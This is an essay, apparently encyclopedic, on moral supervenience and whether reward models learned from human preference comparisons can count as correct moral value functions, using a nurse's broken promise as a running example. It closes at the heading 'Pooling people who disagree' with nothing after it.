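# Moral supervenience and the justification of learned moral value functions

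## The question and the terms it uses

Moral supervenience is the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some natural respect, such as how much pain they involve or whether somebody agreed to what happened. If the thesis is true, a rule could in principle give the correct moral evaluation of any case from a description of its natural features. Engineers who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on human choices build rules of roughly this form. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about and how, if at all, people can know them. Its questions include whether such a rule has anything to be right about and what would justify treating its output as a moral verdict.

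### The nurse's broken promise

A nurse has promised to meet a friend for coffee at four. On the way she finds a stranger who has fallen and cut his arm badly. He accepts her offer of help, so she stops the bleeding and waits with him for the ambulance, missing the meeting with her friend. Three features describe her act: she broke a promise, she prevented harm, and the stranger consented. Most people would call the act permissible, and many would call it her duty. Assigning the act a moral value means giving it an evaluation of this sort, which may be a verdict ("permissible", "wrong") or a grade ("better than walking on").

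The case closely resembles one that the British philosopher W. D. Ross gives in *The Right and the Good* (1930), in which someone breaks a trivial appointment with a friend to help the victims of an accident. The act tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tends to be right because it relieves distress, but whether it actually is right depends on its whole nature. The promise still counts when something weightier comes along. Ross thinks that the person who breaks it will feel some compunction and owes it to the friend to make up for the lapse. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use a similar case (a dinner promise and a drowning child) to distinguish overall evaluations, which are based on everything relevant about an act, from contributory ones, which reflect how a single feature counts for or against it.

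A moral value function is a rule that assigns a moral evaluation to each case described in natural terms. One such function, restricted to the nurse's three features, might begin like this:

| Promise broken | Harm prevented | Consent given | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | permissible |
| yes | yes | no | wrong |
| yes | no | no | wrong |
| no | no | no | permissible |

The top row describes what the nurse actually did. In the second row she bandages a man who has refused her help, and in the third she breaks the promise by staying at home. Three yes-or-no features allow eight descriptions, so the complete function has eight rows. Each row can have one of two verdicts, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. One of them marks every act as wrong, so a rule can be a moral value function and still be a very bad one.

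The bottom row covers both a nurse who keeps her appointment on a quiet afternoon and a nurse who keeps it by stepping past the bleeding man. Any function on these three features has to give both cases the same value, though hardly anyone would judge them alike. This happens because the three features cannot record that an injured man goes unhelped. A fuller natural description would distinguish the two cases. Ross allows that many of an act's features make no difference to its rightness, but he thinks that nobody may set one aside without considering it first.

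A natural feature is a feature of the kind that the natural and social sciences study, such as pain, consent or a broken promise. Philosophers dispute the exact boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), natural facts are usually defined as those we learn about through scientific methods, but this leaves open which methods count as scientific. Even the nurse's three features need careful definition. "Harm" can mean blood loss, which a doctor can measure, or something bad for the stranger, which is an evaluation. Here it means blood loss, pain and the like. "Consent" means that the man understood the question and said yes.

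A moral property is what a moral evaluation ascribes to an act, a person or a state of affairs, such as being wrong, permissible or good. This definition doesn't assume that anything has moral properties in the way that a pavement has the property of being wet, which some philosophers doubt. A bridge principle is a general claim that whatever has certain natural features has a certain moral property. An example is the claim that any act that breaks a trivial promise to prevent serious harm to someone who consents is permissible. Anyone who asserts that the acts described in the table's rows really are permissible or wrong is asserting bridge principles. Without that assertion, the rows are only entries.

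A principle is brute if it is true and nothing further explains why it is true. In *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, McPherson takes the word to mean "inexplicable". This is a stronger condition than having no known explanation. For decades doctors gave patients aspirin without knowing how it relieved pain, but an explanation existed. The initial state of the universe is a better candidate for a brute fact, because there may be no explanation for it.

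### Supervenience, grounding and identity

Saying that the moral "depends on" the natural can mean any of three relations, of which supervenience is the least demanding. Moral properties supervene on natural ones if no two cases can differ morally without differing naturally. This claim comes in several strengths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces it with a bank manager who embezzles a client's money. It seems that no other act could be right if it matched this one in every natural respect, including the sum, the method, the customers' trust and all the consequences. Likewise, if the nurse acted permissibly, so did any other nurse whose situation and conduct were the same as hers in every natural respect.

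Supervenience is a pattern of covariation, and it does not explain why the pattern holds. For example, under a flat sales tax, two items with different shelf prices must also have different prices at the till, so shelf price supervenes on till price. But the shelf price explains the till price, not the other way round.

Grounding is the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another, and it has a direction. A football team wins a match in virtue of having scored more goals than its opponent, not the other way round. If the natural facts ground the moral ones, the nurse's act was permissible because of the harm it prevented, the man's consent and the triviality of the promise. Grounding is a contested notion, and it does not by itself divide philosophers who think that moral facts are natural from those who deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on naturalism points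 out that some who deny it also hold that non-moral facts fully ground the moral ones.

In a case of identity, two names refer to one thing. Water is H₂O, for example, but chemists had to discover this by investigation, and a person can understand the word "water" without knowing it. Similarly, if a moral property were identical with a natural property, no further relation would be needed to connect them, although people might need a good deal of inquiry to discover the identity.

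### How people's comparisons become a score

*Foundations of Large Language Models (2025)* defines a reward model as a neural network that takes an input text and an output text and returns a single number. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and training adjusts the network until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. The network usually starts as an ordinary language model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)*, developers often replace the final layer, which produces words, with a component that produces one number. After training on enough comparisons, the network can score answers that no person has compared. Developers then train a second model to produce answers with high scores, and add a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from its starting point.

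Suppose annotators, the people who make the comparisons, read many short stories like the nurse's and pick the ending in which someone acts better. A reward model trained on their choices would take a description and return an evaluation, so it would have at least the form of a learned moral value function.

The method is not specific to morality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes how Christiano and colleagues used the same kind of comparison in 2017 to train reward predictors for Atari games and simulated robots. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that goodness, unlike rightness, comes in degrees, so a numerical reward is easier to read as an amount of goodness than as a verdict of "right". Comparisons also determine only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of zero does not separate permissible acts from wrong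 ones. Knoks and Slavkovik also worry that a single reward allows for only one respect in which an act can be good. The nurse's act was good in one respect and bad in another, and the total does not separately represent the apology that Ross would say she owes.

### From features to judgements, and from judgements to goodness

The phrase "learning values" conflates two inferences, one from the features of a case to what people judge about it, and another from those judgments to what is good. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery (2025)* gives a typical description of a reward model as trained to predict "how good the response" is, then adds that the training data are annotators' preferences. This is harmless as engineering shorthand, but taken literally it assumes without argument that preferences show how good a response is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment (2026)* objects to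 the same inference, and lists the idea that preferences adequately represent human values among the assumptions behind current practice.

Suppose a hundred people read about the nurse and ninety-five approve of what she did. A reward model that predicts their approval, and that of another hundred people reading a similar story, has succeeded at predicting judgements from features. Its predictions can be wrong, and asking more people about more stories will show where. Whether the nurse did the right thing is a separate question. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) draw this distinction in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, where "Many people find deception to be unethical" describes people, while "Lying is unethical" evaluates lying.

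Spizzirri (2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that a recorded choice might express an ethical conviction, a whim, conformity, a misreading of the options or an attempt to steer the system, and that no amount of further behavioural data could resolve the ambiguity. This conclusion seems too strong for most of these possibilities. Whether an annotator misread the story, for example, is a fact about the annotator that asking again a week later would help to settle. Spizzirri is more convincing in holding that facts about what people chose, however many, are logically distinct from facts about what they ought to choose.

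That distinction goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In Book III, Part I of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he remarks that writers on morality reason for a while about God or human affairs in sentences joined by "is" and "is not", then switch without notice to "ought" and "ought not". He asks them to explain how the new relation can follow from others that are "entirely different from it". Kim and colleagues adopt a modern version from the philosopher Daniel Singer, according to which no valid argument leads from entirely non-normative premises to a conclusion that is normative in the relevant way. The words "in the relevant way" are needed because some valid arguments have conclusions containing a moral claim that the premises don't support. For example, "Few people tell the truth" entails that either not everyone is truthful or deception is ethical, but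 it gives no support to the claim that deception is ethical.

Hume's point leaves the step from features to judgements alone, since that step begins and ends with an "is". It may be a shaky piece of prediction, but it's prediction all the same. The trouble comes with an argument like this:

1. The nurse broke a trivial promise to prevent serious harm, with the stranger's consent.
2. Nearly everyone who considers acts of that sort judges them permissible.
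3. Therefore the nurse's act was permissible.

The conclusion follows only with the further premise that acts nearly everyone judges permissible are permissible. That premise is itself a bridge principle, because wide approval is a natural feature that a survey can measure. Kim and colleagues find a similar premise in work that built a system for choosing between options by vote. The system used data from the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars. The argument is that people gave one option the most points, that the option with the most points is the right thing to do, and that this option is therefore right. The argument is valid, so only its second premise is in doubt. As a counterexample to that premise, Kim and colleagues cite the 77 to 45 vote by which Pennsylvania's legislators denied Black men suffrage in the 1830s.

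They also consider the broader premise that machines should have our values, and object that people often cheat and would not want a machine, or themselves, to adopt everything they observe in others. This is a stronger objection to copying conduct than to learning from comparisons, since a person who cheats can still judge that cheating is wrong. The Pennsylvania vote is harder to dismiss, because the considered verdict was itself wrong. One might keep a weaker link between approval and permissibility by treating approval only as evidence of permissibility, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. That would require a separate argument that the annotators are reliable.

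Hume's observation does not show that bridge principles are false, or that nobody could know one. "The glass contains H₂O" does not follow by logic alone from "The glass contains water" either; the inference needs the true premise that water is H₂O. If a bridge principle is true, we can still ask what makes it true. Väyrynen (2016) holds that supervenience requires explanation because it is a necessary connection, and that a theory that cannot explain it well is in that respect worse than its rivals.

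Naturalists answer that moral properties are natural properties, or are constituted by them, so a bridge principle can hold in something like the way that "water is H₂O" does. Brutalists answer that moral and natural properties are distinct, and that necessities, or the nature of the moral properties themselves, connect the two in a way that needs no further explanation. Zangwill (2019) defends this view in *Brutalist Non‐naturalism and Hume's Principle*. Anti-realists answer that there are no moral facts independent of our attitudes for a bridge principle to describe, so we only have to explain our practice of judging like cases alike.

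## What moral supervenience guarantees about a value function

Gideon Rosen has called moral supervenience "the least controversial thesis in metaethics". Roberts (2018), in *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, reports the remark and argues that philosophers have accepted the thesis too easily. Part of the difficulty is that "supervenience" can refer to several theses, which have different implications for a moral value function.

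### Weak, strong and global supervenience

A possible world is a way that everything could be, down to the last detail. The actual world is one, and in others the nurse walks past the bleeding man. A claim is necessary if it is true in every possible world. The kind of necessity that matters here is metaphysical, and a common example is that gold atoms have 79 protons. Chemists had to discover this, but nothing made of atoms with a different number of protons could be gold.

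With natural properties as the base, the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy run as follows:

- Weak supervenience: necessarily, if anything has a moral property F, it has some natural property G such that everything that has G has F.
- Strong supervenience: necessarily, if anything has a moral property F, it has some natural property G such that, necessarily, everything that has G has F.
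- Global supervenience: any two possible worlds with exactly the same pattern of natural properties throughout also have exactly the same pattern of moral properties throughout.

The weak and strong theses differ only in the second "necessarily". To see what it adds, suppose that the nurse who bandages a man after he has refused her help produces more happiness than she would by leaving him alone. In a utilitarian world, acts are right exactly when they produce the most happiness, so she acts rightly. In a Kantian world, acts are right exactly when they satisfy the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle. Suppose this principle forbids overriding a refusal like his. Then a nurse who does exactly the same thing in that world acts wrongly.

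Weak supervenience allows both worlds to be possible, because within each of them any two acts with the same natural features have the same moral status. Strong supervenience rules out the pair. If the act is right in the utilitarian world, it has some natural property such that every act with that property, in any possible world, is right. The matching act in the Kantian world has that property too, so it must also be right. Global supervenience also rules out the pair if the two worlds match in every natural detail. But it compares only whole worlds, so if they differed by one speck of dust, it would allow every moral fact to differ. Strong supervenience entails the other two, but philosophers disagree about whether global supervenience entails strong supervenience.

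### The case for the strong thesis

The usual argument for moral supervenience generalises from examples. McPherson, whom Roberts quotes, asks us to consider a world identical to ours except that its Rwandan genocide was ethically wonderful. Such a world seems impossible, and the example doesn't seem special, since we get the same result with everyday promises or an insult to a neighbour's hat. Each example suggests a necessary connection between an act's moral character and its other features, and a single general thesis accounts for these connections better than an endless list of them would.

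Sidgwick (1907) gives a different kind of reason in *The Methods of Ethics*. He says that physical facts contain an "accidental or arbitrary element in which we have to acquiesce", but that in matters of right and wrong "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation". He used this as a practical rule against special pleading. Someone who thinks that lying is wrong for others but fine for himself has to point to a difference between the cases. The ban on unexplained variation also favours the strong thesis over the weak one, because if utilitarianism were true in one world and false in another with all the same natural facts, nothing natural would explain the difference.

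Both arguments show more easily that there must be *some* other difference than that this difference must be natural, and Roberts challenges the second claim. We may say that an act was wrong because it was cruel, and that it was cruel because it gratuitously harmed an innocent person. But "gratuitously" means without justification and "innocent" means having done nothing wrong, so each answer uses another evaluative word. Philosophers call concepts like cruelty and courage "thick" because they seem to describe and evaluate at once. Roberts argues that nothing in our concepts guarantees that such a chain of reasons ends in purely natural features.

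This is a good objection to the common view that supervenience follows from the meanings of moral words, but a weaker one to supervenience itself. Roberts accepts that, even on her account of thick concepts, natural features might make each particular act kind or cruel, although we may be unable to pick those features out in natural terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also replies that it is very hard to believe that someone's act could be brave in one world and not brave in another that matched it in every natural respect.

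### From strong supervenience to a function

Suppose strong supervenience is true, and let d be a complete natural description of a possible case. The description has to include the act's relations to everything else, since a promise made ten years ago or a death next week may matter. Let a and b be any two possible cases that fit d.

1. If a is wrong, then by strong supervenience it has some natural property G such that, necessarily, everything that has G is wrong.
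2. Because d is complete, b has every natural property that a has, including G.
3. Therefore b is wrong.

The same reasoning applies with a and b exchanged, and with "permissible" in place of "wrong". All the possible cases that fit d therefore share one verdict. If we define f(d) as that verdict, f is correct about every possible case. Under weak supervenience, the argument holds only for cases in the same world, so we get a separate function for each world. The function for our world would be enough for judging acts that people have actually performed, but not for judging invented stories, which describe cases in other worlds.

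Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, reaches much the same conclusion. He treats supervenience as a constraint on evaluative judgement, and argues that an evaluative theory, at its most abstract, is a mapping from natural features to evaluative ones. The theory is then a long list of conditionals of the form "if objects have natural features N, then they have evaluative features E". Each conditional is a bridge principle, so strong supervenience guarantees that a complete list of true conditionals exists.

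That guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. One reason is that the thesis is conditional: if anything has a moral property, it also has a natural property that necessitates the moral one. If nothing could be right or wrong, strong supervenience would still be true, because there could be no counterexamples, but f would have no verdicts to return.

The thesis also does not favour one set of verdicts over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that supervenience is compatible with the view that everyone ought always to do what one particular person wants. Each of the 256 functions on the nurse's three features gives the same verdict to acts that are alike in those features, including the function that marks every act as wrong. Supervenience does not rule that function out, so anyone who wants to reject it needs moral reasons.

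The correct function might also be extremely complicated. Strong supervenience would hold even if the only natural property shared by all and only wrong acts were an infinite list in which each item specified an entire possible world. The Encyclopedia calls the resulting bridge principles "gruesome". It reports Margaret Little's view that such an over-specific claim explains nothing, and Jonathan Dancy's view that we expect people to be able to use a moral principle. A gruesome list could be accurate and still not help anyone decide whether to stop for a bleeding stranger.

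A list covering just thirty yes-or-no features would contain 2³⁰ descriptions, a little over a billion, and a complete description would have far more than thirty features. Worse, two real cases never match in every natural respect. The next nurse to break a promise will do it on another day, for another stranger with a different cut. Supervenience requires the same verdict only when the descriptions match completely, so by itself it never lets us infer the verdict on one real case from the verdict on another. To do that, we have to know which differences don't matter. According to the Encyclopedia, Joseph Raz makes the related complaint that supervenience neither supplies specific explanations of moral facts nor guarantees that we can find them.

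### When the description leaves out consent

The function f takes complete descriptions, but no one ever has a complete description. If we delete the consent column from the nurse's table, bandaging a man who accepts help and bandaging one who refuses it both have the description "promise broken, harm prevented", though the first is permissible and the second is wrong. A function must return the same value for both cases, so any function of the two remaining features returns the wrong value for one of them.

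More examples would not help. Suppose that a hundred nurses each break a promise in order to bandage a man, and that ninety of the men accept the bandage while ten refuse it. A function that returns the same verdict for every case is incorrect about ten cases if the verdict is "permissible" and about ninety if it is "wrong". With a million nurses and the same proportions, the better verdict would still be incorrect in one case in ten. A numerical score wouldn't solve the problem either, because the two kinds of act would get the same score although one is worse than the other.

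The two cases are consistent with supervenience because they differ in their natural features, since one man said yes and the other said no. The error comes from applying the thesis to a description that omits this difference. A description can safely omit the colour of the nurse's coat, because it makes no moral difference. It could even omit consent if another recorded feature always went with it, such as whether the man held out his arm. A value function therefore needs a description that contains enough to determine the verdict, but we can't infer from supervenience how much is enough.

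### Why a score always supervenes on its inputs

A trained reward model computes its score from the text by a fixed calculation. Apart from tiny rounding differences between computers, the same text always gets the same score, so two texts cannot differ in score without differing in some word or mark. The score therefore supervenes on the input. This does not by itself show that the model has learned any of the structure of morality, even though moral properties are also supposed to supervene on natural ones.

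But any function's outputs supervene on its inputs, because a function by definition returns one output for each input. An untrained network with random settings would pass the same test, and so would a program that counts the letter "e" in the nurse's story, though neither has anything to do with right and wrong.

Moral properties and a value function's scores may both supervene on the natural features that the text describes, but this doesn't guarantee that the scores track the moral properties. Two things can depend on the same base without being otherwise related. For example, the sales tax on a kettle and whether its price ends in a nine both supervene on the shelf price, but nobody could work out the tax from the final digit.

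The comparison also fails across possible worlds. If the developers had hired other annotators, the trained model might have scored the same story differently. The same text gets the same score within a training run but can get different scores in different runs, just as moral verdicts are uniform within the utilitarian and Kantian worlds but differ between them. If we count the model's settings as part of the input, the score no longer varies across worlds, but only because the same calculation on the same input always gives the same result. Moral supervenience, by contrast, is a substantive claim that needs an argument, because moral properties are not defined as the outputs of a calculation on natural features.

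### What belongs in the base

That argument needs an account of which properties count as the base, and each obvious candidate has a defect. If the base consists of natural properties, the supervenience thesis may have exceptions. For example, two worlds could have the same natural facts while only one contains an immaterial spirit that suffers agony whenever anyone ties a bandage. A nurse who bandages a patient might act wrongly in that world and permissibly in the other.

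We could widen the base to include everything non-moral, which would cover the spirit's agony. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty for anyone who thinks that goodness simply is pleasantness. On that view, pleasantness is a moral property, so two situations that differed only in how much pleasantness they contained would differ morally without differing in any non-moral way. If we widen the base further to include all properties, the thesis becomes as trivial as the supervenience of a score on its input, since a moral difference is itself a difference.

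The philosopher Frank Jackson instead distinguishes evaluative words such as "right" from descriptive words such as "round", and takes the base to be the properties that the descriptive words pick out. But a language might lack words for some difference that matters morally. This is a practical worry for any model that reads text, because two cases that differed only in that way would have the same description, just as if the consent column had been deleted.

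Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, suggests that "natural" may cover different things for humans and AI systems. For humans, Lu writes, the natural facts concern things like neurons, hormones, beliefs and institutions, while for an AI system the basic entities are data structures, algorithms and reward signals. Empathy would then be natural for us but have no direct counterpart in a machine, and Lu concludes that the class of natural properties is relative to the "species". Lu is discussing future systems with an ethics of their own, but the suggestion is also relevant to present systems, because a value function has to take its inputs from some class of features.

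It seems to conflate what a thing is made of with what there is for it to describe. Scientists study both neurons and weight matrices, so both are natural on the ordinary definition, whether a person or a computer describes them. A more plausible claim is that a system may be able to represent only some natural features. If it couldn't represent pain, two cases it represented identically could differ in pain, and so in moral status. Its descriptions would then be incomplete, but that wouldn't be a reason to adopt a second kind of supervenience that leaves pain out of the base. Lu also mentions a more abstract notion of the natural that would cover both humans and machines, and a moral value function needs that notion.

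Nicholas Sturgeon argues more generally, from the trouble with the base, that there is no "non-parochial" thesis of moral supervenience. Roberts explains in *The truth in the truth in particularism* that a non-parochial thesis is one that every established view in metaethics should accept. Sturgeon is a naturalist and accepts that the moral supervenes on the natural, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he says that his reasons for accepting this are just his reasons for being a naturalist. Opponents who lack those reasons are entitled to reject the thesis. They may be entitled to a different thesis with a different base, but then the two sides do not share a premise.

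Some philosophers have tried to find a formulation that both sides can accept. Ridge (2007), in *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, answers Sturgeon by reformulating the thesis so that the base includes any property that is either descriptive or non-ethical. Roberts adapts a proposal of McPherson's, on which the base excludes only normative properties that are in a class of their own and properties whose definitions have to mention them. This accommodates the view that goodness is pleasantness, since on that view goodness is not in a class of its own and so belongs in the base. But the thesis then becomes trivially true for naturalists, because the base already contains the moral properties that are supposed to supervene on it.

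Sturgeon's point therefore still holds in part. Naturalists and non-naturalists can accept the same sentence, but naturalists read it as close to a truism, while non-naturalists take it to report a striking connection between different kinds of property. Väyrynen (2009) similarly argues in *Normative Appeals to the Natural* that a stronger claim, that moral facts hold solely in virtue of natural ones, has no adequate justification from premises that nearly all its supporters could accept. He does not argue that the claim is false. Anyone who says that a correct value function must exist "because the moral supervenes on the natural" is therefore not starting from a neutral premise, and should explain which thesis they mean and why they accept it.

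### Hattiangadi's conceivability argument

Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, sets these worries about the base aside and argues that non-naturalists should reject the strong thesis outright. By non-naturalists she means philosophers who hold that moral properties are of their own kind and are neither identical to natural properties nor constituted by them. Her example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless the driver causes the death of one. Suppose that utilitarianism is in fact true, so that the driver may kill the one. The argument then has two steps:

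1. We can coherently conceive of a world with exactly our natural facts in which deontology is true and the driver may not kill the one. (Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good.)
2. In the case of morality, what we can coherently conceive in this way is possible.

If both steps are right, two possible worlds match in every natural respect and differ morally, and strong supervenience is false.

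To support the first step, Hattiangadi observes that deontologists may be mistaken but are not confused about the meanings of words. We do seem unable to imagine a world in which Hitler did everything he actually did and yet did no wrong. Following Alison Hills, she attributes this to moral disgust, which stops us from trying, and she notes that we have no such trouble with the trolley problem. Her argument needs only one violation of supervenience, and a mild one is enough.

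The second step looks more vulnerable, because we can conceive of water not being H₂O even though that is impossible. Hattiangadi replies that this happens because "water" refers to a natural substance with a hidden chemical nature. If "good" worked the same way, it would refer to a natural property, which non-naturalists deny. They could instead insist that the basic moral principles are necessary regardless of what we can conceive. But she has argued that any connection tight enough to secure this necessity, such as identity or the meanings of moral words, would force them to give up their view that moral properties are of their own kind.

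The Stanford Encyclopedia replies with an analogy from chemistry. Someone who has forgotten plutonium's atomic number can conceive of its atoms having 100 protons or 110. It doesn't follow that possible plutonium atoms differ in how many protons they have, because they all have the same number, whatever it is. Similarly, we can conceive of utilitarianism being true or false because we don't know which it is. It is much harder to make sense of two worlds that have the same natural facts but differ in whether utilitarianism is true.

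This reply shows that Hattiangadi cannot rely on our uncertainty between moral theories alone, because being able to conceive of each of two answers is different from conceiving that both are possible. But the reply is persuasive partly because we already believe that plutonium's number of protons is essential to it. Hattiangadi can fairly ask non-naturalists what is essential to goodness in the same way. A naturalist has an answer, and can treat her argument as another reason to reject non-naturalism. Her conclusion is conditional on non-naturalism, so it doesn't count against the strong thesis for anyone who rejects that view.

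Not much would change for a value function if Hattiangadi were right. She keeps weak supervenience, so there would still be a correct function for the cases in our world. She also accepts a version of the strong thesis restricted to worlds that share our basic moral principles, using Rosen's idea of normative necessity. We hold those principles fixed when we say that anyone exactly like Martin Luther King would also have been a good person, and we could do the same when judging an invented story about a nurse. But natural facts would no longer settle the verdicts on their own. A function that was correct here would be incorrect in some naturally identical world, and we could not tell from any natural description, however complete, which of the two worlds we were in.

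## What preference data settle and what they leave open

The data behind a reward model are a very small part of the natural facts. They record which of two texts each annotator picked, and developers can infer scores from these records only by assuming something about how scores lead to choices. The most widely used assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of lessons from voting theory for AI developers.

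### From a score gap to a choice

If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two texts, the model takes the probability that an annotator chooses A to be the logistic function of the difference between them:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In ending A the nurse stops for the bleeding man, and in ending B she walks on. If A scores 1.1 and B scores 0, the gap is 1.1 and the formula gives a probability of about 75 per cent, so about three in four annotators should choose A. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90 per cent. Training starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula.

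Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so scores of 6.1 and 5, 1.1 and 0, or −3.9 and −5 fit the 75 per cent equally well. With the first pair both endings look good, with the second walking on looks neutral, and with the third both endings look bad. Knoks and Slavkovik note that good and bad, unlike right and wrong, leave room for a neutral state between them, and we cannot tell from the comparisons where it lies.

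Preference data leave more than one constant undetermined, because annotators normally compare two answers to the same request. One could add 5 to the score of every answer to one request and subtract 5 from the score of every answer to another without changing any prediction about those comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a program. A network trained on it will still score both kinds of text, but no human comparison supports the difference between a poem's score and a program's. Likewise, if the nurse's ending scores higher than a judge's ending in another story, it doesn't follow that anyone thought she acted better than he did.

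Developers can fix a zero point by asking annotators to judge single answers as well as compare them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) supplements comparisons with judgements of each answer against two fixed thresholds, and proves that this determines both the average score of each answer and its spread. Similarly, we could ask annotators whether each ending is acceptable. The resulting zero would mark where these annotators separate acceptable from unacceptable acts, which is useful to know but is still a fact about the annotators.

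### Partial identifiability

A quantity is partially identifiable if even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of candidates. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out these sets for several kinds of data. Two reward functions belong to the same set if they would produce exactly the same data. The remaining ambiguity matters only when functions in the set give different answers to the question we are using them to answer.

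One of their cases is close to the nurse's. People compare trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, and choose between them with Bradley-Terry noise. Comparisons of complete trajectories determine each one's total reward only up to a constant shift. Comparisons that also include an empty trajectory, in which nothing happens and the total is zero by definition, remove the shift. We can pick the best ending without knowing the constant, because adding the same amount to every ending doesn't change their order, but we can't decide whether an ending is permissible. The empty trajectory has no obvious moral counterpart, because the nurse who does nothing has walked past an injured man. Choosing which act counts as neutral would itself require a moral judgement.

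Skalse and colleagues also find that annotators who make mistakes can be more informative than annotators who don't. If people always chose the better option, a value gap of 0.1 and a gap of 10 would produce identical data, and we would learn only which option is better. With Bradley-Terry noise, people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value, so we can infer the size of the gap from how often they choose each option. But this works only if the noise has that form. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the gap, and that their results assume infinite data that exactly fit the algorithm's assumptions. So when a developer reports that one ending is much better than another, the size of the difference depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes.

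### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Bradley-Terry is one such theory. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could learn about people's aims without assuming any such theory. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which represents her rationality and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. Her policy π specifies what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer who knows π completely has to infer p and R from it.

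Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. The nurse's conduct is therefore compatible with any aims. Watching her for longer would not help, since the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation.

This resembles a familiar problem in science, where infinitely many theories fit any set of observations and researchers prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. They then describe some pairs that are nearly as short as any pair could be. Applied to the nurse, they are:

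- She wants nothing at all, and simply behaves as she does.
- She wants only to do whatever she in fact does in each situation, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing whatever she in fact does, and always fails.

A program for each of these is only slightly longer than a program for her conduct alone. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version. Suppose that she wants the stranger to recover and is fairly good at getting what she wants. She would act the same way if she wanted him to suffer and were equally good at getting the opposite of what she wants. The second program is the first with two minus signs added, so simplicity hardly distinguishes them. But a machine built to promote her aims would help the man under the first explanation and hurt him under the second.

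The weak point in the result is its reliance on a conjecture. The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are simple, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated, citing the intricacy of human biases and the long failure to find a formula for rationality. Those are reasons to think that the sensible pair is complicated, but her conduct is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might derive it from her actual aims. One could also construct strange rivals to any physical theory in the same way, by putting the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and letting the laws do nothing, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

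The comparison with physics weakens the case based on the three degenerate pairs, but it does much less against the reversed pair. A physical theory with two extra minus signs that cancel makes the same predictions, so we would call it the same theory in clumsier notation. But reversing a reward function changes what someone who acts on it will try to do. A difference of a few symbols in length, which depends partly on the programming language, also seems a poor basis for deciding whether the nurse is kind.

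Another reply is to look beyond conduct. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want him to win and have inferred from his confidence that he will. These aims are opposites, but the call fits both. We might be able to tell which aim she has if we could inspect the steps by which she decided and knew what each step represented. This would avoid the theorem, which concerns only conduct, but preference datasets don't record those steps.

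*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for comparison data. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward multiplied by the annotator's attention, plus a default leaning that does not depend on merit. Suppose 75 per cent of annotators choose A over B, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.1. With full attention (a multiplier of 1), the same log-odds would result if A were better by 2 and annotators leaned towards B by 0.9, or if B were better by 1 and annotators leaned towards A by 2.1, perhaps because A is longer. The paper proves that any rewards can be made to fit the data in this way, and concludes that a larger network, a prior over rewards or more comparisons of the same sort could not by themselves identify the right ones. If we assume that there are no default leanings, the data show which option is better, but not by how much.

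Reward models avoid these results because their developers fix the planner in advance. Developers who use the Bradley-Terry formula assume that people usually choose what they value more, and err more often when the options are close in value. A formula with the sign reversed would fit the same choices equally well and give every score the opposite sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such claims "normative assumptions". These include claims about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and nobody can derive them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. In one of their examples of bias, irrelevant information, such as the last digits of a social security number, changed how much people would pay for goods. Someone who calls this a mistake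 goes from a natural feature of the offer, that it varied with the digits, to an evaluation of it as irrational.

Assumptions of this kind therefore work as bridge principles, although they support conclusions about irrationality rather than wrongness. Some wants do seem to be psychological facts that ordinary science can discover. But a developer who treats certain choices as errors to correct has to say what makes them errors. If the developer then interprets the corrected reward as moral value, a second bridge principle has to connect what the nurse wants with what is good.

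### Pooling people who disagree

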